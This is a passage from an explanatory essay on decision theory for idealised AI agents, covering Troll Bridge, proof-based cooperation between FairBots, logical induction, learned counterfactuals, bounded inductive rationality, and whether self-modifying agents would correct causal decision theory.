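Both remedies work surprisingly well. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* describes an optimality result for decision problems written entirely in the logic of provability. The result covers agents that play chicken and agents that search from the best outcome down, if their axioms include a strong enough assumption of consistency.

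Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unappealing, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule works against the agent. In Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge guarded by a troll, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the version for agents that act only on proof, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying put 0.

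A simple agent for this problem crosses if it can prove that crossing brings 10, and otherwise stays. In effect, this agent also plays chicken, because a proof that it doesn't cross would lead to a proof that crossing brings 10. Let $B$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves $B$.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its code, it must have found a proof of "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
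3. PA can retrace the steps by which the agent found this proof and crossed, so it proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA therefore proves both that the agent gets 10 and that it gets −10, which makes PA inconsistent.
5. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves $B$, then crossing does bring −10, which is what $B$ states. PA can follow this argument, so it proves $\Box B \rightarrow B$.
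7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $B$.
8. If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing brings 10, and it stays.

This agent's decision to stay is unsurprising, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that relies on PA can't prove that. But the agent is also certain that crossing would end in an explosion, as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. This certainty is odd, because anyone who trusts PA would say that the bridge is safe.

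A commenter on the post thought the reasoning was sane when put differently. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross. This is a fair defense of an agent that never acts without proof, but it works less well for one that can take risks.

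Demski therefore gives a version with probabilities. The agent is certain of everything PA proves. If it assigns probability zero to either crossing or staying, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, or stays if the expected utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

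Suppose again that PA proves that crossing brings −10, and that the agent crosses. The agent was certain that crossing would bring −10, so crossing can't have had the higher expected utility. The agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. PA can therefore prove that if $B$ is provable, then $B$ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $B$, and the agent stays.

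An agent that saw a 1% chance of crossing for the wrong reason should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, but this agent values it at −10. It would stay even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it ignores how likely the explosion is.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion. In both cases, the agent avoids an action because taking it would be a sign of an internal fault. The usual defense of evidential decision theory is that the agent can notice the fault's influence before it decides. That defense doesn't help here because the agent can't check whether its own logic is consistent.

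Random exploration doesn't help either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which doesn't reason about proofs, may also never cross such a bridge. But if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses without exploring, gets 10 and keeps crossing. The logical agent, by contrast, refuses to cross whatever its prior beliefs.

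### Ways out of Troll Bridge

Each proposed solution drops one of the argument's assumptions. The simplest is to drop the chicken rule, so that the agent never crosses merely because it has proved that it won't. But the five-and-ten problem then returns. A related proposal, which generalizes the chicken rule, judges each action by the lengths of the proofs about it. Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to this proposal.

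Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) considers several other ways to block the argument. One is to drop the assumption that the agent becomes certain of everything it proves. Leaving the agent slightly uncertain can block the argument, but then improving its beliefs makes its decisions worse. Demski finds this unprincipled, since there seems to be no independent reason to relax the assumption only in this case.

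One could also drop the assumption that an action is worth whatever follows from supposing that the agent takes it. The agent would then have separate beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently, and these need only be right about the action it does take. It can prove that crossing brings −10 and still expect 10 from crossing. The argument then fails, because such a proof no longer implies that the agent does not cross on the basis of expected utility. However, someone can take money from an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, as in Demski's scheme with the ticket for Newcomb's problem.

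Demski's own proposal is to keep conditional and counterfactual expectations separate but have them agree in every real situation. Suppose both put the value of crossing at 10 and the value of staying at 0. In the argument, we suppose PA has proved that crossing is bad, which lowers the conditional expectation but leaves the counterfactual one at 10. The imagined agent therefore crosses for a good reason and survives. The argument then fails, so there is no proof that crossing is bad. The real agent's two expectations are always equal, so nobody can exploit a difference between them. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that guarantees this agreement.

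### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem also has the welcome consequence that two copies of a program called FairBot cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot reads its opponent's code, cooperates if it can prove in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. One might expect two FairBots to defect, because each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

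In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and four colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Levine (2026) gives a short argument for this in *Math for AI safety*. Let $\varphi$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves $\varphi$, each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates itself. PA can verify this from the two programs, so it proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $\varphi$, and both cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do.

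FairBot cooperates with any FairBot, including one that another team wrote in another language, whereas a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against a copy with different formatting. FairBot only needs to prove what its opponent does, so it avoids much of functional decision theory's difficulty in deciding when two programs are the same.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 paper, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot. To cooperate with FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot would fail to find a certain proof. PA can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses PA plus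 an axiom stating that PA is consistent.

These programs search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that FairBots still cooperate if each searches only proofs of up to $k$ symbols, provided $k$ is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalized the result for a specific proof system in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Critch had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a proof whose length grows in proportion to the original's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. They show that some sufficient $k$ exists but don't calculate it, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem.

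Duclaux and colleagues also determine what happens when the bounded FairBot plays its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Their proof system and its measure of length treat the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and its opponent cooperates.

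Another of their results closely resembles the five-and-ten problem. It concerns a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". If there is a proof that the program defects, this conditional is provable by explosion, and so the program defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent once $k$ is large enough, even an unconditional cooperator, with which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had stated in 2022 that it would cooperate. Because it proves an absurd statement about what would happen if it cooperated, it misses the mutual cooperation it might have had with FairBot.

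Limits on proof length create a new difficulty for PrudentBot, which must prove, within $k$ symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to $k$ symbols fails. Two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if they can do this and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues trace this to an unsolved question in logic, whether a system can prove in about $n$ symbols that it has no contradiction of length up to $n$.

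### When the better predictor gets less

An agent can reason with reliable proofs and still get a bad bargain. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

The agent uses proof-based UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor. He reasons that it will foresee whatever he writes and choose its best response, so he writes 9. The agent proves that he writes 9. It follows that writing 1 earns the agent 1 dollar and writing anything higher earns it nothing, so it writes 1.

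Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can hurt an agent. As in Chicken, the player who commits without looking has the advantage. The agent can prove that the human writes 9 just by running the human's reasoning. This proof holds whatever the agent supposes about its own output, so the algorithm treats the human's number as fixed. One might object that the human wrote 9 only because of how such agents behave, so the agent should consider what he would have written if they behaved otherwise. Whether the algorithm should treat his number as fixed is again a question about which facts to hold constant, and the agent can't settle it even with perfect proofs.

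### Chance and missing proofs

Proof-based UDT recommends a policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a definite outcome. There is usually no such proof when the outcome depends on a coin toss. The natural alternative is to calculate the expected utility of each policy conditional on $A() = \pi$. But an agent that can work out its own choice gives every other policy probability zero, so probabilities conditional on those policies are undefined. The agent could play chicken by taking any action whose probability is zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than every positive real number.

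Proofs can also be missing in a deterministic world. If other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do, the outcome may depend on whether their searches fail, which PA often can't prove. If the algorithm finds no proof for any policy, it returns the first policy on the list.

Some recent work starts from different assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes the functional relations between agents in a shared rule for evaluating what would happen if one of them changed its behavior. Under this rule, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. This makes the assumption about counterfactuals explicit, but the agents have to agree on the rule in advance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study updateless agents that maximize expected utility. Löb's theorem creates an obstacle for agents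 that must prove their actions meet some standard, and they note that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Troll Bridge shows that reasoning with probabilities doesn't remove every such obstacle, at least if the agent is certain of whatever it can prove.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty of reasoning about impossible suppositions technical rather than philosophical, and say an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's own output were different. The five-and-ten problem fits this view, since changing the search order solves it. Troll Bridge is harder to dismiss as technical, because the known ways around it either give up a principle that seemed reasonable or rely on a theory that nobody had built when Demski proposed it. A more realistic agent would also have to act before finishing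 its proofs, so it would need some measure of confidence in mathematical statements, including those about its own output.

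## Uncertainty about logic and counterfactuals that are learned

Someone can know every line of a program and still not know its output, because running it would take too long. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. Thinking alone can remove it, whereas finding out how a coin landed requires looking. An agent that is still deliberating has logical uncertainty about its own choice.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logic. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and anyone certain of the sum must be equally certain of the digit. A perfect Bayesian would therefore already know the output of every program.

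### A market in logical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 0.5 anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A slow theorem prover outputs a few more theorems each day.

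The traders are programs that use all prices up to the current day to decide what to buy and sell. Their running time may grow at most polynomially with the number of the day. A trader exploits the market if its potential losses stay bounded while its potential gains grow without limit. "Potential" here covers every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor. The older Dutch book test is much stricter, because a reasoner fails it whenever a bookmaker knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't.

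Garrabrant and his coauthors proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. To ensure that such prices exist, they require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, it would trade at every price. But if its orders vary continuously, and it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

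Each price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The inductor also learns patterns well before the theorem prover can confirm them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For large $n$, the inductor is nearly certain by day $n$ that the program's output on input $n$ will be one of the three, even if computing that output would take centuries. If no fast method predicts the distant digits of π, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to each of them being a 7.

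These guarantees don't constrain prices on any particular day, so one could set every price on day 23 to zero and the market would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm is also extremely slow, and nobody can compute how long its beliefs take to become good. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor useful estimates of the computation it needs for a task. A more serious problem for decision theory is that logical inductors aren't guaranteed to have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from a false statement, such as one that the agent takes an action it doesn't take.

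### Conditioning on one's own action

An agent could use a logical inductor to follow evidential decision theory. It would calculate its expected utility conditional on each output of its program and choose the output with the highest value. Since it doesn't yet know its output, one might hope these conditional values are sensible.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that learned counterfactuals can be wrong. Suppose the agent can take five or ten dollars each day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. This trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes ten, and gets its stake back if the agent takes five. The trader is rich enough to set the price, so the agent takes five. The trader then makes the same bet the next day, and because it never loses money, the agent takes five forever. This is a version of the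 five-and-ten problem in which the agent is misled by a bet that is never settled instead of a vacuous proof. The agent could prove what each action pays in this example, but in harder problems it has to generalize from experience, and it has no experience of the actions it never takes.

The obvious fix is to make the agent explore with a small probability $\varepsilon$, as epsilon-greedy learners do. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent takes ten, and the agent learns to take ten on all but about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches a related scheme in which an agent learns from what earlier agents did and what traders predicted.

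Exploration can be dangerous. If an agent takes each available action with a probability of at least one in a thousand, and one of its options each day is fatal, its chance of dying within a year is at least about 31%. Exploration also means that an agent may take an action either because it looks best or because its exploration rule requires it, and other agents may be able to foresee only one of these cases.

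### Agent simulates predictor

This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The earliest post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page is by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent can work through the predictor's reasoning to find out what is in box 2 before it chooses. Conditioning on its own action then doesn't change its belief about what is in the box, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this argument, so it leaves box 2 empty. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have taken only box 2 and found the money in it.

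Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is exactly as powerful as the agent and shares its beliefs. Suppose the small prize is 1 dollar and box 2 contains 10$p$ dollars, where $p$ is the predictor's probability that the agent takes one box. Suppose also that the agent explores by doing the opposite of its usual choice in 1% of rounds, and that the predictor knows the usual choice but can't tell which rounds are exploratory.

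| Usual choice | $p$ | Payoff from one box | Payoff from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | 9.90 | 10.90 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

An agent that usually takes one box finds that it gets a dollar more whenever it explores by taking both, so it makes that its usual choice. The predictor comes to expect this, and the agent's payoff falls from $9.90 to $1.10. When the agent explores now, it takes one box and gets only 10 cents, so it has no reason to switch back. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it.

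If the predictor could also foresee the exploratory rounds, the agent would instead learn to take one box, because it would find about 10 dollars whenever it took one box and 1 dollar whenever it took both. Exploration that the predictor can't foresee works like a randomized trial. It removes the correlation between the prediction and the action, so the agent learns the causal effect of its action even though it set out to follow EDT. A defender of CDT could say that the agent has learned the truth, but the agent would have preferred to be one that never explored in this way.

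Demski proposed that an agent choose its policy using an early, weaker state of its beliefs. With those beliefs, the agent can't yet simulate the predictor, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy. It is hard to know how early that state should be, because an agent with beliefs too immature to simulate the predictor may also be unable to choose well.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns facts that the agent has already worked out. Suppose the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a much stronger predictor doesn't. The agent can take five or ten dollars. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken five had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take five when the bit is 0 and ten when it is 1. But when the bit is 0 there is no reward to win, and when it is 1 the agent can't change what it would have done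 had the bit been 0. It therefore learns to take ten every time and misses the reward. Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping secrets, where people with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have a secret. A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy for both values of the bit, as in updateless decision theory, but a logical inductor has no such prior.

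### Counterfactuals as beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a view, which he credits largely to Sam Eisenstat, that a theory of counterfactuals might only impose consistency conditions and leave the rest to the agent's beliefs and experience. Similarly, the axioms of probability only require that the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow sum to 1, and don't determine how likely rain is. On this view, it is a mistake to respond to the failures above by looking for correct counterfactuals that the agent must have before it can learn.

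The weakest condition, from the discussion of Troll Bridge, requires counterfactual beliefs to be right only about the action the agent takes. Demski calls a theory with little more than this condition "permissive", because agents can satisfy it and still disagree forever about Newcomb's problem.

To show why, he considers repeated play against a perfect predictor, with 1 dollar in the small box and possibly 10 in the other. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that it will take one box. Two hypotheses compete:

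| | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: the contents are fixed | $10p$ | $1 + 10p$ |
| Logical: the contents follow the choice | $10$ | $1$ |

If the agent is nearly sure to take both boxes, both hypotheses give that action a value of about 1, so the agent can't use the result to distinguish them. Suppose instead that $p$ is 0.5. Taking one box is then worth 5 under the physical hypothesis and 10 under the logical one, while taking both is worth 6 and 1 respectively. The agent takes one box and gets 10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. But an agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis concludes that the 10 dollars were already there, and that it would have got 11 by taking both. So a trader that bet on a value of 1 for taking both boxes loses money, even though its hypothesis is right about the result of every action the agent actually takes.

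With conditional bets, this trader would have got its stake back, and the logical hypothesis would win over time. Demski calls his proposal for Troll Bridge "restrictive" because it makes counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones wherever the agent gets good feedback. A two-boxer can object that refunding the bets decides the dispute in advance, because it discards the claims about untaken actions that the physical hypothesis relies on. Demski's main answer is his Dutch book argument against CDT.

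Eisenstat once gave another defense of the permissive agent. The agent takes one box only to gain information, so it could coherently believe that the predictor fills the box only when the agent is experimenting. No experiment could refute this belief. Demski reports that Eisenstat later accepted the Dutch book argument, but the example still shows that learning may not settle what would happen if the agent took one box without experimenting.

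Demski wants a theory that handles Troll Bridge for agents that are certain of whatever they can prove. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a different theory of learning agents, questioned the motivation for this and asked for a concrete problem in which an agent would do badly because it lacked that certainty. Demski replied that he probably couldn't produce one. He still expects a very capable learner to reason logically internally, in which case a theory of its training wouldn't explain how that reasoning avoids the trap. This is a good reason to study the question, but little reason to think that learning agents will fail without an answer. The restrictive theory also wouldn't be updateless, so it wouldn't help with the hidden bit.

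### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid counterfactuals altogether. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round $t$ it picks an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of the option's reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given.

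One of their examples shows why this helps. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 if it chooses B. No agent can know its own choice here and choose optimally. If it knew it would take A, B would be worth 1, so it should take B. If it knew it would take B, B would be worth 0, so it should take A.

A hypothesis, in this theory, is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$ in each round. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

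$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

Second, it needs a reason to turn down attractive promises. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. Over the set $M$ of test rounds, the hypothesis's record

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T}(r_t - h_t)$$

must fall towards minus infinity as $T$ runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

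One hypothesis recommends A and promises a reward of 0.5. A always yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.5 from some point on. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must also earn at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking A in almost every round.

Oesterheld and his coauthors build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a discredited hypothesis eventually gets another test.

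The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. With the payoffs divided by 11 to fit the scale, taking one box always yields 0.91 and taking both always yields 0.09. When the agent tests the hypothesis that recommends one box and promises 0.91, it receives 0.91, so it learns to take one box. This agrees with EDT, although the agent never calculates a conditional probability. The result requires the predictor to foresee the agent's choices during tests as well. If the predictor knows only the agent's usual choice, as in the version of agent simulates predictor above, taking one box no longer guarantees a fixed payoff, and the theorem doesn't apply.

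Theories of learning often use a different standard, minimizing regret, which is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, an agent takes one box with probability $p$. Taking one box pays $1/4 + p/2$, and taking both pays $p/4$ more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes both earns 0.25 with no regret, so minimizing regret leads to the lowest reward. A two-boxer would say that regret is the right measure and that the agent with 0.25 was offered less.

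When two such agents play each other, each must earn in the long run at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed action, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of these agents settles arbitrarily close to it. For example, the two could cooperate and get 2 each, or they could cooperate in 60% of rounds while one exploits the other in the rest, for averages of 2.4 and 1.2.

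In the proof, cooperation can survive because the opponent defects whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 3. The agent then gets only 1, so it trusts the hypothesis less. The threat of future punishment plays no role, because the agents aim only at the current round's reward. The proof shows that cooperation is possible, but it relies on two agents built to coordinate their tests and punishments, so it gives little reason to expect cooperation between agents designed by separate teams.

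### Common ground with reinforcement learning

Oesterheld and his coauthors compare their theory to the law of effect, the psychological principle that animals repeat responses that were followed by satisfaction. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the same idea. The agents in their theory also try actions, observe only the rewards of the actions they tried, and favour those that have brought high rewards.

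The promises correct for unfair tests. Suppose poor rounds offer a choice between 0.2 and 0.4, and rich rounds offer a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number, and another takes the smaller number in rich rounds. If the agent tests the first policy only in poor rounds and the second only in rich ones, it sees averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers the worse policy. Promises remove this bias because the first policy can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and achieve both. Random testing, which epsilon-greedy learners use to explore, would also remove the bias. But it needs a source of randomness that the environment can't predict, and the agent above learned from such tests to take both boxes.

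The theory of bounded inductive rationality also assumes an endless series of decisions in which no mistake is final. Its agent has to keep testing every hypothesis that consistently predicts more reward than the agent expects, even those nobody would think worth trying. This takes more computing power than any single hypothesis uses. Oesterheld and his coauthors prove that an agent covering every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit, except in trivial cases. A neural network trained by reward doesn't have this extra computing power. It adjusts its weights gradually, and once it has almost stopped taking an action, it may never gather the evidence that would make it take that action more often again.

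## Would an agent correct its own decision theory?

A capable agent that can rewrite its own code doesn't have to keep a poor decision rule. If it can foresee that the rule will cost it money, it has the same reason to replace the rule as to repair a faulty sensor. Choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, and a very capable agent might well choose better than its programmers could. The programmers could then leave the agent to find the ideal theory, and would only need to build it to notice its own mistakes.

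Soares and Fallenstein agree that CDT and EDT agents able to modify themselves would fix many of their own faults. But such an agent would use its current rule to compare possible replacements, and some of the rule's mistakes don't look like mistakes when judged by that same rule.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Suppose a CDT agent knows that it will soon play the twin prisoner's dilemma, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Events happen in this order:

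1. The agent may rewrite its code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each of the two agents may rewrite its own code.
4. They play.

A rewrite at step 1 affects both players because the copy inherits it. If the agent keeps CDT, both players will defect and the agent will get 1. If it adopts a rule that cooperates with the copy, it will get 2, so CDT recommends replacing CDT with that rule.

Suppose the agent misses this chance. At step 3, its rewrite can no longer affect the other player, so CDT recommends remaining a defector for the usual reason. The agent does not rewrite its code, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

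The agent has the same preferences at both steps, but it holds different things fixed. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals its optimization target. A CDT agent's target changes over time because more of the world moves beyond its causal influence. The agent would give up something of value to prevent this change, and would adopt a rule of always choosing whatever was best by the causal counterfactuals at the time of the rewrite.

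Arbital gives the example of a CDT agent that becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem later that morning. If the predictor scans the agent at 8am, the rewrite can affect the prediction, so the agent rewrites itself to take one box. If the predictor scanned it at 6am, the agent believes it can't affect the prediction and rewrites itself to take both. A good predictor foresees the rewrite from either scan, so the agent gets $1,000,000 with the 8am scan and only $1,000 with the 6am scan, purely because of the timing. Similarly, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with a copy made at 8am and defects against one made at 6am, although the older copy rewrites itself in the same way.

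Researchers call the new rule Son-of-CDT. An EDT agent would also rewrite itself, for example to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, but it might not end up with the same rule. At 7am it could still regard taking one box as evidence of a favourable prediction at 6am, and so plan to take one box in both cases. Two agents with the same utility function could therefore end up with different decision rules after correcting themselves.

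### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use retro blackmail to show how someone could exploit what remains of CDT after the rewrite. The threat is the same as in counterfactual blackmail, where paying costs the agent 100 million dollars and refusing costs it 150 million. This time, however, the researcher has the agent's original source code. The agent can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides what to do, and he takes that possibility into account.

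The agent would do best if it were the kind of agent that uses this opportunity to make itself refuse. The researcher could then work out from the original code that it would do this, and he would not release the virus.

A CDT agent doesn't do this, because the researcher's conclusion depends on the original code, which the agent can no longer affect. Let $r$ be the probability the agent assigns to the researcher concluding that it will pay. The agent then expects to lose $100r$ million if it leaves its code alone and $150r$ million if it makes itself refuse. The researcher can follow this calculation too, so he releases the virus and collects his money. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay 49 million to *prevent* the repair, because it would then lose 149 million in total instead of 150 million.

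The agent wouldn't benefit from rewriting itself earlier if the researcher has code from before the rewrite. The original code is in the agent's causal past from the moment it starts running, so only the programmers can act early enough. Under CDT, they should write an agent that refuses. Even programmers who accept CDT therefore have a good reason not to leave the choice to a CDT agent's own calculations.

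A defender of CDT could borrow Neal's argument about detailed simulations. If the researcher makes his prediction by running the original code, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. Suppose it thinks the odds are even, expects the other one to leave its code alone, and cares only about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, making itself refuse saves the real agent 100 million. If it is the real agent, this costs 50 million. The expected gain is

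$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 50 = 25$$

million dollars, so CDT recommends the repair after all. But this defence fails if the researcher reasons about the code without running it.

### Reflective stability

An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, reasoning as it does now, it would not choose to change in that respect. CDT is unstable for an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem. A stable agent is not necessarily a good one. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. Such an agent is stable because it would build only successors that care about the same thing. A rule that always picks the first option in alphabetical order could also be stable, since it would pick "alphabetical decision theory" over "causal decision theory".

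It is less obvious that instability is a fault. *getting unstuck on counterfactuals* discusses an argument in which someone uses CDT to design an agent and concludes that the agent should follow FDT. If this shows that CDT is mistaken, it is odd to rely on CDT's advice. The post's answer is that people have to start reasoning from somewhere, and can then revise their principles and judgments in light of each other. A causalist doesn't need to revise anything, because installing a different rule can be the best act available now even if the acts it later produces are irrational.

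James Joyce, a defender of CDT, makes a similar point with two characters, Rachel and Irene. Rachel takes the extra 1,000 dollars in a version of Newcomb's problem, but Irene refuses it and gets rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be the type of person Irene is. But Joyce writes that in saying so, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

Arbital's reply is a case where this attitude loses the agent money. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent pays an assistant 100 dollars to threaten to shoot it if it takes the 1,000 dollars. Later it unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another 100 dollars, and does. If the predictor foresaw this too, the agent ends up with 800 dollars instead of the 1,000 it would have had if it had hired nobody.

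Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a related argument by Ahmed. Two-boxers rely on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, which CDT seems to violate. In the assistant's case, a causalist can answer that the agent didn't know it would get the second offer. If it had known, it would have looked for a threat it couldn't cancel.

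For updateless agents, Demski and colleagues prove a positive result. Take any policy $\pi_m$ that involves rewriting one's own code, and let $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$ be the policy that behaves the same way outwardly without any rewriting. A robot following it might only pretend to use the soldering iron on its own circuits, for example, and then act as the altered robot would have acted. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, in the sense that results depend only on outward behaviour:

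$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_m] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{eff}(\pi_m)]$$

Every policy that involves rewriting then has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But a CDT agent that chooses one action at a time may need to rewrite itself to control what it does later.

The theorem offers limited reassurance because it covers an agent that settles everything in one calculation, and so has no later decisions of its own to trust. A realistic agent can't foresee all its choices and has to work some out as they arise. Demski and colleagues also prove a result for agents that choose one response at a time, but they have to assume that the agent's separate choices already fit together well. They call their results sketches and say that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they give much practical advice.

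### How often such cases would arise

Retro blackmail needs an opponent who has the agent's old code and can work out what it leads to. Such opponents are very rare among humans, but more plausible for programs, whose code people can copy and study. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent's own programmers know it unusually well. If they could predict with 90% accuracy whether it would cooperate with them, the agent would already be in a Newcomblike problem with them.

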